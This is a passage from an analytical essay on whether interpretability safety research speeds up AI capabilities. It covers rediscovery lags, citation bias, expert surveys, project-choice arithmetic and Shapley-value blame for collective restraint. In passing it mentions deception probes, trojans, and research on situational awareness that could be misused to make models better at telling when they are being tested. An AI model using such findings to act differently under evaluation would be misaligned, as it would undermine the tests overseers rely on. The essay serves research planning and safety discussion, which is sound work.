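The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for as easily, is almost twice the gap on public ones. Correcting Epoch's average for this would give nearly eight months. However, according to the analysis, people often run open models through outside companies, and poor service from these companies may make the models look worse than they are. The gap also varies between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test about assembling IKEA furniture.

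Rediscovering an insight could take longer than the few months these figures suggest, because copying something that is known to work is much easier than finding it unprompted. A developer that is behind knows that the result is possible and how good it has to be. Its engineers can read papers, hire people who worked on the leading model, or train their own model on the leading model's answers (distillation). They may also learn which changes help only in combination, which is hard to find by trial and error.

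A developer can also match a rival's score without the same insight, by using different ideas, better data or more chips. Four months therefore doesn't measure how long a particular idea takes to spread, let alone to be rediscovered. It may also be too long, because developers of open models often have less computing power than the leading labs, and an imitator with more could be faster.

This mistake can make spillover seem negligible. In the worked example, where the milestone is three years away, using an average lag of four months instead of four years cuts the expected advance from 23 days to about ten minutes.

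Catch-up times are more useful for estimating the adoption lag, but they probably underestimate it for most interpretability findings. A rival's better model puts obvious pressure on a lab to respond. Primer's paper and code created much less pressure, and most open developers ignored its convolutions for years.

### Credits and citations

Researchers don't always report their influences accurately and completely, which makes it harder to tell which discoveries were independent. The H3 paper is unusually helpful because it explains how research on induction heads influenced its choice of tasks. But even when a paper credits an influence, the same work might have been done without it.

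Hill and Stein found something like this in structural biology. The database records when a team collected its experimental data, so they could identify teams that had already started when a rival published. Those teams often used the rival's findings to complete their own structures. They also took 1.4 years longer to upload their work than teams whose rivals beat them at the last moment, partly because they added more structures and analysis. Anyone who read only the later papers might wrongly conclude from the borrowed results and the long gap that these teams depended on the winner and were far behind.

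Citation counts are also biased towards famous groups. When a high-reputation lab beat a low-reputation one to a result, it received 65 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. When a low-reputation lab beat a high-reputation one, it received only 46 per cent. If machine learning is similar, citations will exaggerate how much later work owes to well-known teams such as Anthropic's, and understate what it owes to people like Evan Miller, who proposed his fix for attention sinks on a personal website.

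A missing citation is also poor evidence that an idea was found independently. An engineer may have heard the idea in a talk or from a colleague who read the paper. The influence can also pass through several designs. Mamba's short convolution, for example, came from H3.

Lab secrecy makes the lag even harder to estimate. Suppose a safety researcher publishes an idea in 2026, and outsiders learn in 2028 that a frontier model uses it. The lab may have discovered the idea in 2024 and kept quiet, in which case her paper made no difference to that lab and there was no two-year lag. Or its engineers may have taken the idea from her paper without crediting it, in which case counting the model as an independent rediscovery would overestimate λ. A released model can establish only the latest possible date of discovery. For example, OpenAI must have found its fix for attention sinks before it released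 gpt-oss, but the model doesn't show how long before.

### Asking experts

People who have worked at frontier labs know things that outsiders can't find in papers, so it is worth asking them to guess how long rediscovery would take. Neel Nanda thinks a lab could rediscover Goodfire's methods for less than $25 million, but that is an estimate of the cost once a lab has decided to try, not of when it would decide.

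A better question is how likely a lab would be to find the insight within a year if nobody published it. A probability of *q* corresponds to a constant rate of −ln(1 − *q*) per year, and the average lag is its reciprocal. An answer of 60 per cent implies an average lag of about thirteen months, and 20 per cent implies about four and a half years.

Experts tend to overestimate *q* if they have already seen the solution, because good solutions look obvious afterwards. It is safer to describe the problem and ask what they would try before showing them the solution. If nobody suggests anything similar, a later claim that any competent engineer would have thought of it deserves less weight. Hill and Stein's survey is another reason to expect answers that are too high, although those biologists were judging the threat to their own work, and an engineer at another organisation may feel less threatened.

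### A procedure for one finding

A researcher who wants to estimate the lag for a particular finding could do the following in a few days.

1. Write down the finding and what it would do for a model. A different idea that makes hers unnecessary should also count as a rediscovery.
2. Decide whose work to count. If she is choosing her own project, she should include everyone else. If she is proposing a rule for all safety researchers, she should leave out everybody who would follow it.
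3. Search for earlier versions, including ones with other names and ones hidden inside larger designs. If the idea is already public, she should estimate how long the labs would otherwise take to get a good reason to try it.
4. Choose ten comparable findings that are at least two years old, before checking whether anyone rediscovered them. Count the independent rediscoveries in the first two years after each one, then divide the total by twenty to get a yearly rate. Do this once with only the clear cases and once with the doubtful ones included.
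5. Ask several people who build large models for the probability described above, and convert their answers into rates.
6. Take the lowest and highest plausible rates as the range. Estimate the adoption lag separately, since it would delay the labs' use of her own finding too.

As an invented example, suppose the ten findings had four clearly independent rediscoveries and six doubtful ones. The rate is then between 0.2 and 0.5 per year, which means an average lag of two to five years. Because ten findings are a small sample, 90 per cent intervals widen the range to between fourteen months and fifteen years. If the experts' probabilities run from 30 to 60 per cent, they imply lags of about one to three years. A reasonable range covering both estimates would be one to fifteen years. She should put several values from this range into the formula and average the results.

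The range should extend to shorter lags if the finding fixes a problem that engineers already run into or improves a score they already measure, if someone has just released a tool that makes the discovery easy, or if several groups have recently published related results. It should extend to longer lags if the benefit appears only at large scale or in combination with other changes, if the experts suggest very different solutions, or if almost everyone who studies the question is motivated by safety.

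Other observations should widen the range in both directions. The average rate is a poor guide to the next finding if some of the ten comparable findings were rediscovered three times and most never were, or if the next finding concerns a part of the model that frontier developers keep secret. Most comparable findings will also date from before AI agents could run many experiments by themselves. Such agents may have shortened the lag much more for some kinds of insight than for others.

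## Choosing projects in the light of the estimates

A researcher should consider the rediscovery lag and how much the finding would help a lab before following a spillover heuristic. The table combines the two for a milestone three years away, assuming that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the project succeeds and labs adopt the result.

| Efficiency gain | Average lag of one year | Average lag of five years |
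|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 hours | 18 hours |
| Threefold | 7 days | 81 days |

If the gain is 1 per cent, she can drop the heuristic without estimating the lag, because the milestone would arrive only 32 hours early even if nobody ever rediscovered the finding. Most interpretability projects probably belong in this row, given how little the field has done for capabilities so far.

For a threefold gain, the lag matters a great deal. Dropping the heuristic loses 81 days if others would take five years to find the gain, and 7 days if they would take one. But 7 days is still about ten times the 18 hours in the row above, which is the loss from a 1 per cent gain that others would take five years to find. The average lag would have to be less than seven months for a threefold gain to lose as little time as that. The likelihood that labs would find an insight within a year or so is therefore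 a good reason to drop the heuristic when the finding is modest, but a poor reason when it is very large.

The heuristics fit this table badly because they sort projects by topic. The rule against studying architecture and training dynamics covers questions that labs also study, so many of the findings it prevents have short lags. Being warier of foundational insights makes more sense, since they are likely to produce large gains, but this advice also ignores the lag.

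### Three illustrative projects

A researcher can't look up her project in the table, because she doesn't know what she will find. She has to weigh the possible results by their chances. Suppose she is choosing between three projects, with invented numbers:

- a probe that detects deception and also helps engineers slightly with debugging
- a study of how attention develops during training, which would show labs how to save a sixth of their training compute
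- a theory of how networks store concepts, which has a 2 per cent chance of working and would then triple efficiency

Labs and others would take one year on average to match either of the first two results, and five years to match the theory. For the theory, the formula gives 0.02 × (ln 3 / ln 15) × e^(−0.2 × 3) = 0.0045 years, or about 1.6 days.

| Project | *g* | λ | Chance of success | Advance if nobody else finds it | Expected advance |
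|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 1.01 | 1 | 100% | 32 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Attention study | 1.2 | 1 | 100% | 25 days | 1.2 days |
| Theory | 3 | 0.2 | 2% | 3 days | 1.6 days |

If we ignore the chance that labs would rediscover the results themselves, the attention study looks about eight times as harmful as the theory. Accounting for rediscovery removes 95 per cent of the attention study's effect but only 45 per cent of the theory's, which makes the theory slightly more harmful. A researcher who only asked which project was likely to help a lab would avoid the attention study and feel safe working on the theory, because the theory fails 49 times out of 50.

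The order of the theory and the attention study depends heavily on the guesses. If the theory has a 1 per cent chance of working, its expected advance falls to 0.8 days. If others would take two years to match the attention study instead of one, its expected advance rises to 5.5 days. If she thinks lags of one year and four years are equally likely, the average is 6.4 days. Since the lag is hard to estimate, she shouldn't choose between these two projects on the basis of a 0.4-day difference. The probe comes last under all of these changes.

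She can also start work on the theory and decide later whether to continue and whom to tell, an option the average doesn't reflect. The theory will probably fail, in which case she has done no harm. If it begins to succeed, she can make those decisions knowing that success would bring the milestone forward by about 81 days. Deciding later is much less useful with the attention study, because even certain success would move the milestone by only about a day.

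### Others may also find the safety use

Rediscovery reduces a project's benefits as well as its harms. If somebody else would soon have built the deception probe, the researcher can take little credit for the deception it catches.

Separate groups sometimes develop similar safety techniques at the same time. One participant in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* praised activation additions, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. Others pointed out that a separate group had developed a very similar technique, inference-time intervention, at the same time. As far as one of them remembered, that technique was inspired by interpretability research on a model that plays the board game Othello. If either group had worked on something else that year, safety researchers would still have had the basic method.

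To compare harm and benefit, we need a common unit. Let *b* be the number of days by which the researcher would accept an earlier milestone in exchange for having the safety result in use when it arrives. Let μ (mu) be the yearly rate at which other people would find the safety use and put it into practice. Let *t* be the largest advance the capability gain could cause, ln *g* / ln *r* converted to days. The project does more good than harm if:

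***b* × e^(−μ*H*) > *p* × *t* × e^(−λ*H*)**

The chance of success cancels out if the same result produces both the benefit and the harm. Dividing both sides by e^(−μ*H*) gives:

***b* > *p* × *t* × e^((μ − λ)*H*)**

If others would find both uses at the same rate, the exponential equals one and rediscovery no longer affects the condition. The attention study must then offer a safety benefit worth 25 days, the same as if nobody else were working on it. If μ is 0.2, because labs notice savings in compute faster than they notice safety uses, a benefit worth 2.2 days is enough. So "they would have found it anyway" justifies a project only to the extent that others would find the capability use sooner than the safety use.

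A project can meet this condition and still be a poor use of a year. Suppose the deception probe has a safety benefit worth 30 days, but others would build one at a rate of one per year, which reduces its expected benefit to 1.5 days. A less impressive project with a benefit worth 10 days, which others would complete at a rate of 0.1 per year, has an expected benefit of 7.4 days. The probe's expected benefit is low because others would probably build it anyway, and its spillover of 1.6 hours is negligible by comparison. The full condition is therefore that a project's expected benefit minus its expected harm exceeds the same difference for the researcher's best alternative.

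Funders can apply the same test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability first estimate how much it would improve safety compared with other uses of the same resources. They worry, for example, that heavy spending on it could delay safeguards based on models' behaviour.

The formula probably discounts safety benefits too much for foundational work. It counts a safety result only if nobody else would have found it by the milestone, but other safety researchers may need years to turn an early result into something useful. Getting the early result two years sooner could matter even if somebody else would have found it by the milestone.

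### What researchers recommend

In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan collected opinions from several researchers on whether to publish interpretability findings. The contributors seem to disagree widely, partly because they rely on different estimates.

The most relaxed of them, who signed only as Richard and was apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, thought publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was straightforwardly good. The danger ranked so low among his worries that he assumed most objectors were following a moral rule instead of weighing consequences. His position depends on *g* or *p* being small for nearly every project. It doesn't depend on the rediscovery lag, since a finding that labs can't use does no harm however long they would have taken to reach it. However, the few exceptions could be the findings that matter. In the example above, all of the theory's expected harm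 comes from one outcome in fifty.

Barez and colleagues also oppose restricting the research. They discuss four kinds of risk: false confidence in a model's safety, tools that fail in deployment, attackers who exploit published findings, and money diverted from other safety work. They don't list spillover. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened attack and defence together, and that openness lets others check results. This is a reasonable reply to concerns about misuse, but it doesn't address concerns about timing, because a milestone could arrive early even if attackers and defenders gained equally.

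In his 2023 contribution, Neel Nanda urged researchers to worry less about publishing and more about what they work on, arguing that research likely to cause direct harm if published is mostly not worth doing. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. But he thought it was too hard and too paralysing to track indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field or producing a fundamental insight that others later build on. He told newcomers to relax, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a capability advance.

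Nanda's advice works well for effects that all interpretability projects share. If every paper makes the field slightly more popular with capabilities researchers, that effect cancels out when a researcher compares two papers. He also thought it would be good if such researchers switched to interpretability, because their current work is probably worse for safety. But fundamental insights don't cancel out, since only the theory could produce one. A researcher who ignores them because they are hard to estimate treats the theory's 1.6 days as zero. Nanda can accept this if he expects the safety value of such insights to be much greater, so his position depends mostly on *b*.

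In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes three filters for choosing projects. The work should matter, interpretability researchers should have a comparative advantage in it, and it should be possible to study it empirically on today's models. The second filter lowers μ, because it favours projects that other people are less able to do. It may also lower λ. If only interpretability researchers can find something, the labs' capabilities teams would take a long time to find it themselves, so any spillover lasts longer. A longer spillover does little harm in the talk's example, steering a model so that it doesn't think it is being tested, because that would hardly help anyone build a stronger model.

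His 2026 defence of using models' internals in training goes further than his 2023 advice. He thinks it is currently hard to do research in that area that is clearly net negative, and he expects to learn something useful for safety even from people who only want better capabilities. His argument depends on *p* staying low, which he expects. If a lab built the necessary software, his argument would be weaker even if the research itself stayed the same.

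Stephen Casper advised that it may often be best to avoid working on anything too risky to publish. Secret findings can still leak, and others may copy them, so secrecy reduces *p* but not to zero. If the theory succeeded and had a 10 per cent chance of leaking soon, the expected advance would still be about eight days. Secrecy also reduces *b*, because fewer people can use the result for safety. A 2023 essay concluded that an interpretability lab that released nothing would be useless to everyone else.

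Casper's rule has little effect where rediscovery is fast. A researcher who avoids the attention study delays the milestone by 1.2 days and loses whatever safety value the study would have had. Casper's advice makes most sense for findings with a large *g* and a small λ, and for people with a good alternative. He and Nanda nearly agree, since both would rather choose another project than do harmful research in secret. Casper added that anyone who does risky research should have no financial stake in the results, which would exclude many employees of frontier labs.

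### Choosing safer targets

Researchers could try to choose questions whose answers are useful mainly for safety, instead of avoiding risky findings one by one. The commenter who praised activation additions in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recommended studying models' values, or something else directly relevant to alignment. This commenter thought that researchers who explore a network without a particular target will find many easy results, most of which will help capabilities. A project can still be ambitious, but researchers should be able to predict broadly what its results would be good for, and they should publish only those that bear on the safety problem.

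This position depends on predicting which findings will have a high *b* and a low *g*. One participant replied that it judges ambitious interpretability by the wrong standard, because that research aims for general understanding rather than quick solutions to particular problems. Another thought targeted work was probably faster at the problems it targets, but that exploration is more likely to help with problems nobody knew about. This is a serious drawback of targeted work in safety research, where a hidden motive may be one that nobody thought to look for.

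The record of activation additions also gives the commenter mixed support. Activation additions developed into steering vectors, which Barez and colleagues say need few resources and are useful for reducing flattery or increasing honesty. But a vector that works on one set of examples often works worse on related tasks, so they recommend combining steering vectors with other methods. A narrow target may have kept *g* low, but *b* has turned out smaller than the commenter probably hoped.

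Research aimed at a safety problem can still produce results that are easy to misuse. Another participant worried about interpretability research on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. Researchers need to understand situational awareness to know whether they can trust a safety test, but somebody could use the same findings to increase it.

The commenter who favoured targeted work also thought that a solution to superposition would be more beneficial if very powerful AI were close, and net negative if it were further off. In the model, however, a closer milestone usually makes spillover worse. Both can be true if labs take a long time to adopt the solution. If safety researchers could use it within months but labs needed two years to build it into new architectures, it would have no effect on a milestone one year away, though safety researchers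 would already be using it by then.

Someone else in the discussion proposed developing simpler models that are easy to understand but work differently from the best-performing ones. Insights into these would transfer poorly to frontier models, so *p* would be close to zero, but the safety benefits wouldn't transfer well either unless labs switched to the new designs. One reply compared the proposal to building a very safe campfire next to someone else's huge dangerous bonfire.

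Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has proposed measuring each method's effect on capability. Researchers would test the method on a safety goal, such as detecting trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), and on general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. They would then favour methods that improve safety without improving general capability. A defender of this approach argued in an online discussion that the alternative, trusting researchers' intuitions about their own work, is very unreliable in deep learning.

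This test would have caught the smeared-key experiment, which gave small models a new skill. It would have missed the original description of induction heads, which changed no model but later inspired H3, and probably also Goodfire's hallucination experiment, whose main attraction for a lab was cheaper rewards. In a small experiment, an unchanged score is weak evidence that labs would gain nothing, as Canon layers show. The test gives a good estimate of the direct part of *g* in the model tested, but it doesn't measure what engineers could do with the new understanding or how soon they would have had it anyway.

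### When everyone has the same excuse

A researcher who relies on a short rediscovery lag is making an old argument. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument, which shares its name with Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019). A scientist might think it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but take a job at a lab that makes them because another scientist would otherwise fill it. Each scientist's reasoning may be correct, but the weapons exist because they all reason this way.

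The same thing can happen with spillover. Suppose ten safety groups are about to publish the insight from the earlier worked case, which saves 30 per cent of the computation. The labs alone would take five years on average to find it, and the milestone is three years away. Each group can truthfully claim that holding back would change nothing, because the other nine would still publish, but if all ten held back, the milestone would arrive 26 days later on average.

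Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes a similar case in which ten people each release a copy of GPT-2 and the first release does all the damage. He proposes dividing the damage with the Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games. We imagine the groups acting one after another, record how much each adds to what the earlier ones have already caused, and average over every possible order:

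**share of group *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*i* and the groups before it) − *v*(the groups before it)]**

Here *v* is the total effect of a set of groups. With ten identical groups, each comes first in a tenth of the orders and adds nothing in the others, so its share is 2.6 days. By this method, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, while the individual counterfactual would give them none.

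Individual counterfactuals can also overstate responsibility. If a capability advance of 48 days requires each of four papers, then each paper is counterfactually responsible for all 48 days, for a total of 192. The Shapley shares are 12 days each. Shapley shares always add up to the actual total, which makes them attractive for dividing credit or blame.

These shares are less useful for deciding what to do. Suppose a lab is certain to find the 30 per cent saving before the milestone. If all ten safety groups stopped, the milestone would still arrive on the same date. But if we count the lab as an eleventh discoverer and compare with a world in which nobody finds the insight, each group's share is 4.4 days, so the ten groups together are blamed for 44 days of speed-up that they can't prevent.

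The shares also depend on how we count the participants. If we count the lab as ten teams that could each have found the insight, a safety group's share falls from 4.4 to 2.4 days. Sempere found the same problem in an invented example about vaccination in India. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but for only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten organisations.

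Critics of the method have suggested using Shapley values to assign credit afterwards, but basing decisions on better models of the counterfactuals. A community that can coordinate can treat itself as a single decision-maker and estimate what would happen without any of its work. This correctly gives 26 days in the example with ten groups, and zero when the lab is certain to find the insight.

So the objection succeeds only if the researcher's choice influences other people's choices or is correlated with them, as it might be if they all follow the same advice. Glover also discussed "spirals", which Pomona College (2021) illustrates with a party that always loses. One missing vote doesn't change the result, but it can discourage other supporters from voting, until the party loses far more than one vote. Similarly, a respected researcher who ignores a publishing norm may persuade others that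 the norm no longer holds.

Glover thought it could also be unfair not to do your part, even if it doesn't change the outcome. He contrasted a non-voter with someone who stops helping to push a car and so makes everyone else push harder. A group that publishes while nine hold back is more like the person who stops pushing. The others have given up their papers, and because of that group they gain nothing in return.

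But a norm that needs everyone's cooperation can easily fail. If each of the ten groups independently has a 90 per cent chance of following it, the chance that all of them do is only 35 per cent, and the expected delay falls from 26 days to about 9. With two groups, it would be about 21 days. Restraint therefore works best when few groups are close to an insight and outsiders are far behind.

The same reasoning applies to safety benefits. If every safety researcher skips a project because others will find its safety use, nobody may find that use at all. When a community decides as a whole, λ and μ include only people outside it, who usually have less interest in the safety use. Suppose that for the attention study λ falls only slightly, from 1 to 0.9, because labs do most of the searching, while μ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. An individual should require a safety benefit worth at least 5.5 days,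 but the community should require only 2.2, so the project looks better when researchers decide collectively.

It doesn't help the theory in the same way. Most people who might find either use of the theory are safety researchers, so λ and μ fall together and the required benefit stays close to the full 148 days. Nanda thought solving superposition was well worth the spillover, while the commenter who preferred targeted work mostly expected a solution to do more harm than good. If a solution tripled efficiency, they would mostly disagree about whether understanding how models store concepts is worth reaching the milestone five months early.
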